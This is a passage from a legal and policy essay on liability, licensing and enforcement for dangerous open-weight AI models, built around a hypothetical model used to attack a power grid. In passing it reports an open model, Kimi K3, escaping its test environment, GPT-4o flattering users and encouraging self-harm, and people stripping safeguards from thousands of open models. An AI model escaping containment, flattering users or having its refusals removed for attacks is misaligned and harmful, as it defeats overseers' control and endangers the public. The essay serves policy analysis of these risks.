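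Critics can reply that a shield leaves some victims with no one to sue, and that a model may be riskier than its grade indicates. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to reach frontier ability while staying under a compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and letting a model use more compute when it answers. If the shield depended on training compute, some dangerous models would qualify for it.

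A graded liability rule still looks best, provided the grade comes from tests of a copy with its safeguards removed. Developers of models that add little to what attackers can already download would not be liable for other people's misuse. Developers of models in the middle would be liable if they were careless. The developer of the grid model would be strictly liable. Any developer that hid a test result should lose its protection.

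The Future of Life Institute's milder alternative for states contains an exception for models that a third party has substantially altered. If removing refusals counts as a substantial alteration, attackers could end the developer's liability by training the model on a hundred examples. Drafters should exclude the removal of safeguards from any such exception.

### The limits of a developer's terms of use

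The grid model's developer would probably publish its weights with terms that forbid attacks on infrastructure. These terms are a contract with the people who accept them, and someone who gets a copy from a friend or another website may never have agreed to them.

The developer would have to rely on copyright against such a person. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that ignoring the conditions of an open-source license could infringe copyright, but that case concerned model-railroad software written by people. American copyright protects only works with a human author, and a training run sets the weights automatically, so a court might find that nobody owns them. Courts have hardly tested terms of use for weights. Nobel and colleagues write only that badLlama, a version of Meta's model without its safeguards, "plausibly violates" Meta's license.

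The people in the blacked-out city never agreed to the terms, so the terms can't take away their rights. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. A developer can require its users to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay, but it could recover at most $20 million from the startup and probably nothing from the attacker.

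Terms of use work best against a company that has assets and a reputation to protect. The developer could sue such a company for breaking them, or threaten to, and the company might withdraw its altered model. The terms could also help victims who sue the developer for negligence, because a ban on attacking power grids, for example, shows that the developer foresaw such attacks.

Checking who downloads the weights would help victims more than a longer list of forbidden uses, because investigators would have names to start from. Those names would be much less useful once someone had reposted the weights elsewhere. The Commission's guidelines let developers make these checks and keep the open-source exemption, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly.

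## Enforcing the law on weights that are already public

A developer's terms of use cannot take a published model out of circulation. Two months after the grid model's developer posts the weights, the regulator might decide that the model is too dangerous for anyone to have. The developer cannot switch off other people's copies, so the regulator has to act against the people and companies that store, run or share them.

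### What nobody can undo

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Even if Hugging Face removed the files, people could keep using and sharing their copies unmonitored.

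Casper and colleagues also report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report hundreds of such variants of gpt-oss alone.

The best protection so far has to be put in place before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research in which leaving harmful material out of the training data resisted tampering more than ten times as well as defenses added after training. Leaving out such material may not help much with the grid model, because attacking a control system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

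Model weights can become public without the developer's consent. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but in March 2023, about a week after the announcement, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies stayed available.

A late order can still slow the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, and speed matters. If people downloaded the grid model as often as gpt-oss, an order would come after about 700,000 downloads if issued one week after release, and after 6 million if issued two months after. Many of those downloads would be repeats, but an attacker needs only one copy.

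### Hosts, clouds, businesses and people with copies

| Rule | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | How failure would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders to hosting sites | Established sites, and people who download casually | File-sharing networks, foreign sites, people who already have a copy | Officials who look for a copy still find one quickly |
| Duties on cloud providers | Customers who rent chips from domestic companies | Attackers with their own hardware, stolen accounts or a foreign provider | Investigators trace attacks to machines outside the scheme |
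| Bans on commercial use | Businesses with assets and a reputation | Criminals, and businesses that don't know which model a supplier uses | Auditors find the model in products under other names |
| Offenses of possession or distribution | People the police can identify and arrest | Anonymous and foreign holders | Police find copies only while investigating other crimes |

Orders to hosting sites are the easiest of these controls to enforce, because a few sites handle most downloads. A site can recognize exact copies of a file automatically, but a person has to judge whether a renamed or altered model is still the banned one. The Take It Down Act of 2025 already imposes a similar duty in the United States, giving platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. A law on models could use the same deadline, but only the regulator should be able to send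 notices, since companies might otherwise use them against competitors. The regulator could then measure the order's effect by having staff look for the model every month and record how long they take to get a working copy.

Cloud providers would find it much harder to spot the grid model. At one byte for each of its 400 billion parameters, it needs about 400 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a single server with eight high-end chips. Thousands of honest customers rent servers like that. Suppose there are 20,000 customers in total, 10 of whom are planning attacks, and a provider's check flags 80% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 8 attackers and about 200 honest customers. Reading customers' files to tell them apart would destroy the privacy that many of them pay for.

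In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for dangerous hacking. Running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training one, so it would not have triggered a report. A more realistic rule would require providers to remove the banned model from their catalogs, keep records of who rents large servers, and act quickly when the government warns them about a particular customer.

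A company can easily obey a ban on commercial use if it knows which models it is running, but many companies don't know. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. A business that buys a customer-service tool may not know that it contains one of them. The ban therefore needs a disclosure rule that makes each supplier list the models in its product and the models those were derived from.

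Criminalizing possession would make criminals of many harmless people on the day the law took effect. The law would need to include time for people to delete their copies, a defense for those who didn't know what they had, and permits for researchers and utilities' security teams. Criminalizing distribution is narrower and probably a better use of enforcement resources, because one distributor can supply thousands of users.

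### Whether driving a model underground is enough

All four rules work best on people who have something to lose. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks that is good enough. MacCarthy argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail them, and that a ban is more enforceable than critics suppose. People would need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law applies to all of these companies. MacCarthy expects that a banned model would still circulate underground, but that ordinary companies would avoid it.

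The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, gives the usual reply that a ban would cut off legitimate American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

Both could be right about the grid model. Suppose 1,000 honest organizations and 10 equally dangerous groups planning attacks use it, and a ban persuades 95% of the organizations but only 2 of the groups to stop. Use falls by 94%, but expected harm falls by only a fifth, from $500 million to $400 million. The ban may even leave society worse off. If utilities were gaining $300 million by using the model to find and repair flaws, and lost 95% of that, they would lose $285 million while expected harm fell by $100 million. The ban would have to stop 57% of the attackers to break even, unless it exempted the defenders.

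MacCarthy's case is strong for accidental harm and much weaker for sabotage. Security researchers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, had escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems. If the danger is that ordinary companies will run agents that escape, then removing 95% of the companies removes most of the danger.

Attackers also differ in skill. The attacker who blacked out the city in the earlier example used a startup's unrestricted coding assistant. A ban would have closed the startup, and the attacker would have had to obtain the weights and run them without the startup's help. Some attackers would give up at that point, but nobody knows what share, and the value of a ban depends on that share more than on anything else.

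### PGP, DeCSS and the Liberator pistol

Governments and courts have tried to control published software before, and the results give some idea of who gives up.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a license, but copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules were looser for printed books than for computer files, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the software from it.

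The same rules worked on companies. Netscape gave foreign users a version of its browser with deliberately weak encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of its encrypted messages in eight days. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, but remnants of the weak encryption stayed in many products, and researchers could still exploit them in 2015. The controls left honest customers less safe for most of a decade, while anyone determined to get strong encryption could do so.

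DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, appeared in 1999. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, and in January 2000 a federal court in New York ordered it to take the program off its website. The magazine's publisher, Eric Corley, complied but linked to hundreds of other copies, and that August Judge Lewis Kaplan banned the links as well. Kaplan said he was troubled by the objection that DeCSS was already widely available online, but he reasoned that refusing an order for that reason would reward people for helping to spread it.

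A California appeals court reached the opposite result in a 2004 trade-secret case. It lifted an order against Andrew Bunner, who had also posted DeCSS, because so many people had published the program that it was probably no longer a secret. Norwegian courts acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, the teenager who had released it. People printed the code on T-shirts, and free media players can still unlock DVDs. Companies had less success selling the same ability. In 2004 federal courts ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed within months.

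The case closest to the grid model involves a 3D-printed gun. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days, before the State Department told the group to remove them because posting them might have been an unlicensed arms export. The group obeyed, but the files stayed on file-sharing sites. In 2018 the department settled with the group and agreed to let it publish the files, but several states persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the settlement.

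In each case the named defendant or the established companies obeyed, but determined people kept the software. That fits MacCarthy's prediction about ordinary firms and Peng's about everyone else. Model weights should be somewhat easier to suppress than these programs were. Students at MIT fit a DVD-unlocking program into a few lines of code, whereas the grid model takes up 400 gigabytes and needs an expensive server. But enforcement would have to be more complete than it was for the film studios, which could tolerate some copying, because a city can't tolerate even one successful attack on its grid.

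### How courts have treated code as speech

The encryption rules led to the strongest rulings in favor of publishing code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to post an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein*, the appeals panel held in 1999 that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and courts had too little chance to review their decisions. The court later withdrew that opinion, and the government then relaxed its rules before any rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but sent the case back without striking down the rules.

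When *2600* appealed, the court in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) also accepted that DeCSS was speech. It upheld Kaplan's order because the program also performed a function, and the law targeted that function. A government may regulate what code does for reasons unrelated to the ideas it expresses, as long as it doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to.

The courts never settled the question for gun files. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), an appeals court declined to suspend the export rules during the lawsuit and avoided ruling on free speech. It reasoned that the group's loss would be temporary if it won, but that files posted in the meantime would stay online forever. That reasoning applies directly to weights and favors a government that acts before publication, but it is little help to one that acts two months later.

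Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than Bernstein's program, because people don't read them for their ideas. A court following *Corley* would probably let the government order a site to remove the grid model. A ban on linking to the weights is riskier, since it could apply to journalists and researchers. Judge Kaplan limited his ban on links to people who knew the illegal copy was there, knew it was illegal, and linked to it in order to spread it. A drafter could use the same test for weights.

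### Why US export controls exclude published weights

Export controls could help keep the grid model away from foreign attackers, but they mostly stop applying once its weights are published. The Export Administration Regulations don't cover unclassified software or technology that someone has "published", which means made available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting a file on a website that anyone can visit counts as publishing it. A company might therefore need a license to send controlled software to a customer in Beijing, but that customer could download it freely once the company had posted it publicly. A developer that gives its weights only to approved researchers hasn't published them in this sense. Anthropic hadn't published the weights of the two models in Commerce's June 2026 letter either.

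In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

Commerce can narrow the exclusion, as it has done for guns. Under a 2020 rule, ready-to-print firearm files stay under export control even after someone has posted them online. A similar exception for weights would give officials grounds to order an American site to take the grid model down, though no American export rule would remove a copy from a server in Shanghai. Such an order would still face the free-speech arguments, and the exception might need a new statute. In its summary of the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that Congress didn't pass, the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that Commerce lacked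 clear authority over transfers of AI systems.

### Britain's offense for abuse-image generators

Britain has gone further than the United States in making certain models illegal to possess. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. "Anything" includes programs, electronic files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and directors who consented to their company's crime are also guilty.

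The offense targets people who adapt models for this purpose. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offense won't criminalize the developers of the general-purpose models that offenders start from. The factsheet says the images were already illegal, but the adapted models, which offenders were selling to one another, were not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports abuse imagery, discovered one page linking to models built to depict 128 named victims.

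Under the act, a site that stores such a model for a user commits no offense if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. People who had no reason to suspect what they held also have a defense. The government can permit approved organizations to hold these models for testing.

The offense doesn't appear to be in force yet. Parliament passed the act in April 2026, but only some provisions started on June 29, according to the law firm briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (DWF, 2026). In late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offense as prospective throughout the United Kingdom. The November notice of newly started offenses that Powell summarizes in *MOJ circular* doesn't include it. No prosecutions under it have come to light, and prosecutors can't use it for conduct before it starts. They do prosecute people for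 the images themselves. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years for crimes that included making and selling them. Police also have guidance on separate new offenses covering tools that fake intimate images, which the Home Office issued in October as *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

A legislature could write a similar offense for models adapted to attack infrastructure. It would cover a copy of the grid model that someone had trained further on substation attacks. It might not cover a copy from which someone had only removed the refusals, because that person could say they wanted an assistant that never refuses and had no particular purpose in mind. Abuse-image generators have no legitimate use outside testing and law enforcement, but a utility's engineers might want the same model as an attacker. The infrastructure offense would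 have to depend more on the holder's intent, which is harder to prove.

### Chinese developers and the limits of jurisdiction

If the grid model came from a Chinese company, most of the legal controls aimed at developers would fail. An American court can hear a case against a foreign company that does business in the United States, but Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments, and a company with no American assets can ignore a fine. A government still has some leverage over a developer that wants paying customers. That leverage may be growing, because some Chinese developers now require large commercial users of their open models to negotiate separate agreements.

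#### What the DeepSeek bans left alone

Several governments acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app from February to April, though people who already had the app could keep using it. Australia banned the company's products from federal government devices.

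None of these measures restricted access to the weights. Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek's R1 model to their cloud services in the same week as the Italian order, and anyone in Italy could still download it. The measures still addressed the regulators' concern, which was personal data going to China, because a model running on a machine in Milan sends none there. But they would be useless against a model that is dangerous wherever it runs.

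In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China described breaches that autumn at several of South Korea's largest banks. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The 2025 suspension of the app had ended long before and was unrelated to hacking, but even a permanent ban would not have disabled the attacker's tools.

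#### The July 2026 dispute

American officials considered much broader measures. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that the administration had looked at four of them in 2025:

- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American exports
- an official warning about the laboratories, to discourage companies from using their models
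- an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
- rules against Chinese open models based on Commerce's powers over technology supply chains

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea.

The Entity List would probably do less than its supporters hope. It restricts what Americans may send to a company, and downloading a company's weights doesn't send it anything. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the list when CAISI downloaded its GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* cites a Reuters report that a government panel had approved listing DeepSeek too, but the administration held back. A listing could still scare American companies into dropping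 a model, and it would make it harder for the model's developer to buy chips.

The supply-chain rules are legally vulnerable because they rest on an emergency-powers law that doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly for that reason, and anyone distributing weights could make the same argument. Congress avoided the problem in 2024 with a statute that forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). A similar statute could name dangerous models and would apply to American hosts, but models already downloaded would keep working because, unlike TikTok, they don't depend on their owner's servers.

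An order making hosts liable for breaches would be close to a ban, because no cloud company can guarantee that a model is secure. It would also push users to run Chinese models on their own machines, where nobody is watching.

Technology companies objected within days. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others published an open letter defending open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). More than 230 organizations eventually signed it, according to *Responsibility follows control* by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source project Drupal. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic supported a ban and called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

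Buytaert would block a release only if it made a catastrophe much easier and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move access to another country. The second condition is a good test for measures against Chinese models, and most of them would not meaningfully reduce the danger from attackers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* also suggested that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce.

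By July 24 the administration was defending open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Senior officials, including Lutnick and Bessent, debated sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being, according to a New York Times account cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The unpublished framework that the White House finished in August says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September takes a gentler approach, promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

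#### The House chairmen's report

The two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on November 20 after a seven-month investigation into how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. They mainly compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress learned of the danger from that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

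*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, create an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, test Chinese models systematically, and build up American open-weight alternatives.

The proposed bar would be easier to enforce than a general ban because federal contractors want to keep their contracts, and a false statement to the government can lead to heavy penalties. The bill of materials would deal with suppliers that don't know, or don't mention, where their models came from. Auditors could check the bill by testing products for signs of a Chinese model, and frequent mismatches would show that the bar was failing. The chairmen found that the United States has no open-weight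 alternative that competes on price and performance, so contractors would have to pay more or accept weaker models.

The bar would protect against only one of the two ways a Chinese model could cause a blackout. A utility that ran such a model in its control room might be exposed to a hidden flaw or a planted instruction, and the bar would prevent that. The other danger is an outside attacker using the model. The chairmen worry about this too, citing an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from wide release in April. Keeping Zhipu's model out of federal offices wouldn't stop attackers from using it, because they don't need a utility's permission or a federal contract.

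Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese laboratory from posting its next model. MacCarthy thinks it might cooperate on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as it already does with the United States against child-abuse networks. He also thinks the United States would have more to bargain with if every model had to pass American safety tests to enter its market. China may also act for its own reasons. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. Such restrictions could keep a future grid model off the internet more effectively than any American order, but China would choose which models to restrict, and probably wouldn't base that choice on the risk to American power stations.

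## Combining liability, licenses and fines

A legislature can use liability, licensing and fines together on the developers it can reach. American drug companies already need approval for their products and face penalties and lawsuits. The instruments can make up for one another's weaknesses, but a badly drafted statute can let one cancel another.

### A minimum standard with liability above it

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that a minimum safety requirement and liability often work better together than either alone. Suppose three developers each plan to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident. Two are large companies, each with $300 billion in assets, and the third is a startup with $4 billion. One large company's model could do $200 billion of harm, and the other two models could do $20 billion each. A basic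 test costing $5 million would halve the risk, and a safety program costing $40 million would remove it. The regulator can't tell which model is the most dangerous, so it has to require the same of everyone. Any liability is strict.

| Cost of care plus expected harm, in $ millions | Large company, dangerous model | Large company, ordinary model | Startup, ordinary model | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
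| Liability alone | 40 | 15 | 20 | 75 |
| Required basic test alone | 105 | 15 | 15 | 135 |
| Required safety program alone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Required basic test plus liability | 40 | 15 | 15 | 70 |

The startup expects to lose at most $4 million, so liability alone gives it no reason to buy a $5 million test, but the rule makes it buy one. The prospect of damages then leads the company with the dangerous model to run the full program, which the rule doesn't require. Without liability, the regulator would do best to require the full program of everyone, but with liability it should require only the basic test. This illustrates Shavell's general result that the required minimum can be lower when developers also have to pay for harm.

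The result assumes that the most dangerous models belong to companies that can pay for the harm they cause. If the startup's model could also do $200 billion of harm, the startup would still run only the basic test, and it would be cheaper to require the full program of everyone. The grid model's developer is in much the same position, so most of the pressure on it has to come from the required minimum.

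Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson gave a different reason for using both in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). Under negligence, a company has to guess how much care a court will demand, and it may guess too low. Suppose a developer could pay for the whole blackout, and it can choose between the $100 million precaution, which removes the risk, and a $10 million test, which halves it. If it thinks there is less than a 36% chance that a court would call the cheaper option careless, it saves money by choosing the test. A required minimum limits the damage from such guesses. Kolstad and colleagues also concluded that the minimum should be lower than it would be without liability.

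Fines and damages come out of the same assets, so collecting one can leave less for the other. If a startup has $20 million left after an accident that did $50 million of harm, a $10 million fine would halve what the victims receive. A statute can prevent this by letting the state collect its fine only after the victims have been paid.

### What a license does to a lawsuit

The main drafting choice is how compliance affects a developer's liability. Compliance could have no effect, count as evidence of reasonable care, or make the developer immune.

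Suppose evaluators test whether the grid model can break into substations, find that it can't, and the regulator licenses it. Criminals then use the model to take over several hundred thousand home car chargers and switch them on and off together, which destabilizes the grid and blacks out the city. Before the release, one of the developer's engineers had suggested checking for this kind of attack, but managers refused because the license didn't require it. The check and the resulting fix would have cost $2 million. If the attack had a 1-in-10,000 chance, the expected harm was $50 million, so skipping the check was careless by Hand's test.

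The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is at most $5 million. The table uses assumed odds to show how the legal effect of the license could change the developer's decision.

| Effect of the license | Victims' chance of winning | Expected damages if the developer skips the check | Does it pay for the check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | $4.5 million | Yes |
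| Evidence of reasonable care | 60% | $3 million | Yes |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $1.5 million | No |
| Full immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

If the license has no effect on liability, the jury considers only whether the developer should have run the check. That works well here, but it would be harsh on a developer whose regulator had examined the charger attack and wrongly dismissed it.

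American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care. The jury would hear that the model passed its review, and also that nobody reviewed chargers. A presumption protects the developer more, because the court assumes that the developer was careful until the victims prove otherwise. The engineer's suggestion might be enough to prove carelessness, but victims can't count on finding such a record. With full immunity, the developer would owe nothing even if the managers' refusal were public knowledge.

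Courts have allowed something close to immunity when the government's review was thorough. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst inside a patient, and the Supreme Court held that he couldn't bring state-law claims against the maker because the FDA had fully reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let claims proceed over a pacemaker that went through a lighter review. The FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 on a lighter one. Thorough review doesn't protect drug makers in the same way, because the statute for drugs is different. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a musician who lost an arm after a drug injection sue the maker, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warnings.

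A good rule for AI would count a license in the developer's favor only for dangers that the evaluators examined, and only if the developer told them everything it knew. Under this rule, the license would not help the developer in the charger case. If the developer had told the evaluators about its engineer's suggestion and they had found no danger, the developer would have a strong defense. Developers would therefore have a reason to tell evaluators what worries them.

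### Dean Ball's private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much broader shield. A government commission would license several private certifiers, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that joined would have to meet the certifier's published safety standards and pass a yearly audit. In return, people harmed when a customer misused its models couldn't sue the developer in tort. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also stay liable for models that escaped during its own testing, so the shield would cover the charger attack but not the Hugging Face break-in.

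Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and a company that had to pay for every misuse of general intelligence couldn't stay in business. Without a liability shield, Ball expects judges and juries with no particular expertise to write the first real safety standards, and a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Tort law is also an expensive way to help victims. By the estimates Ball cites, they receive about half of what defendants pay, compared with 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

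The comparison with electricity is weak for a hosted model. A power company can't see what its customers are planning, but the grid model's developer can read their requests and refuse them. The vaccine program pays victims from a fund when they can't sue, but Ball's proposal has no fund.

#### Certifiers that compete to be lenient

Developers would choose their certifier, so certifiers might attract business by asking for less. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, sees the same danger in Illinois's audit requirement. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) predicts that auditors paid by developers will compete to cause them the least trouble, and that only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit will discourage companies from hiring an auditor who approves them without scrutiny. Ball's shield would make such a lawsuit much less likely.

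Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would strip all its clients of protection. Developers would then avoid a certifier known to be lax. But the threat may be too small to work. The protection saves the grid model's developer about $50 million in expected damages. A 5% chance of losing it costs $2.5 million, so the developer would still save money by choosing a lax certifier whose standards were $30 million cheaper to meet. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a license, which Ball calls a "blunt instrument", especially if most large developers had chosen the same certifier.

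#### Immunity before anyone knows the risk

A developer would receive the liability shield before anyone had found the charger attack. Ball replies that competing certifiers would update their standards faster than a government agency could. The victims might also be able to sue over the rejected check under the exception for gross negligence, though they would have to show much more than ordinary carelessness.

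Ball would also accept a narrower shield, which could cover only accidents with less than, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, the developer would have either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection, so the blackout victims could sue. But this version would remove liability for harms that developers can afford to pay for, where it deters best, and keep it for disasters too large for them to pay for. Changing the shield to a presumption for accidents of every size would preserve more of the deterrent, but Ball thinks some developers would then decline to join.

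### Bills that offered developers a shield

California considered a version of this idea in SB 813. Senator Jerry McNerney's first version of the bill would have made certification a defense to any claim for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. That went well beyond Ball's proposal, which covered only misuse by customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that immunity removes a reason to take care and makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and that certifiers would audit their own independence. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal. Both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill.

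By May 2025, SB 813 offered certified developers only a presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The legislature passed a later version in August 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a voluntary framework for independent assessments and mentions no protection from lawsuits. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed the bill in September, along with another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

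Illinois's SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have required less of developers. It would have protected them from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met some basic transparency requirements. PPC Land (2026) describes critical harms as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. Because the protection didn't cover smaller harms, a developer could have avoided liability for a citywide blackout but still owed damages for destroying one substation.

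OpenAI endorsed the bill in April. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that Bullock called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the shield. Experts had told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and the state later enacted a different frontier AI law.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, but Congress has not enacted it. The bill would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models to serve clients, provided that the developers publish technical information about the models. It would make little difference to liability for the blackout, because the attackers weren't serving clients.

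The Great American AI Act draft would shield the auditors instead. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, people who suffered a loss from a model couldn't claim against the organization that had audited it. Without some protection, few auditors would risk having to pay a share of the damages from a $500 billion blackout. But an auditor with complete immunity has less reason to be careful, so capping its liability would be a better compromise.

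### What federal bills would do to state law

A federal law can also weaken liability and fines by preempting the state laws that provide them. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would have left in place general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and state laws on how people use or deploy AI. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum therefore expected states to keep control of product liability.

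Under the draft, the blackout victims could still have sued for negligence, but California couldn't have fined the developer under SB 53 for skipping a promised test. The draft might also have blocked a state statute that made frontier developers strictly liable, because such a statute isn't a general law and developers could argue that it regulates how they build models.

Bullock thinks courts would judge a state law by what it does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred California from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so the state banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because its effect was to regulate slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a rule about deployed chatbots might be struck down if developers could obey it only by changing how they train their models. The draft also defined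 "development" to include deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy, so states couldn't have created release licenses.

Even a clause that preserves common-law claims may not protect them fully. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The federal safety statute preserved common-law claims, but the Supreme Court still blocked hers because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. If a federal regulator gave AI developers a similar choice of safeguards, a developer could cite *Geier* against the blackout victims' claims. The AI statute should therefore state that federal standards are minimums and that meeting them doesn't bar a claim.

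#### Anthropic's draft and the December bills

The bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have preempted state laws on frontier AI, but not state child-safety laws. The FRONTIER Act did much the same in July. Hashim reports that Anthropic's bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could have affected suits like California's against OpenAI.

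The federal controls offered in exchange were weak. Evaluators would have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To block a release, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model on the market.

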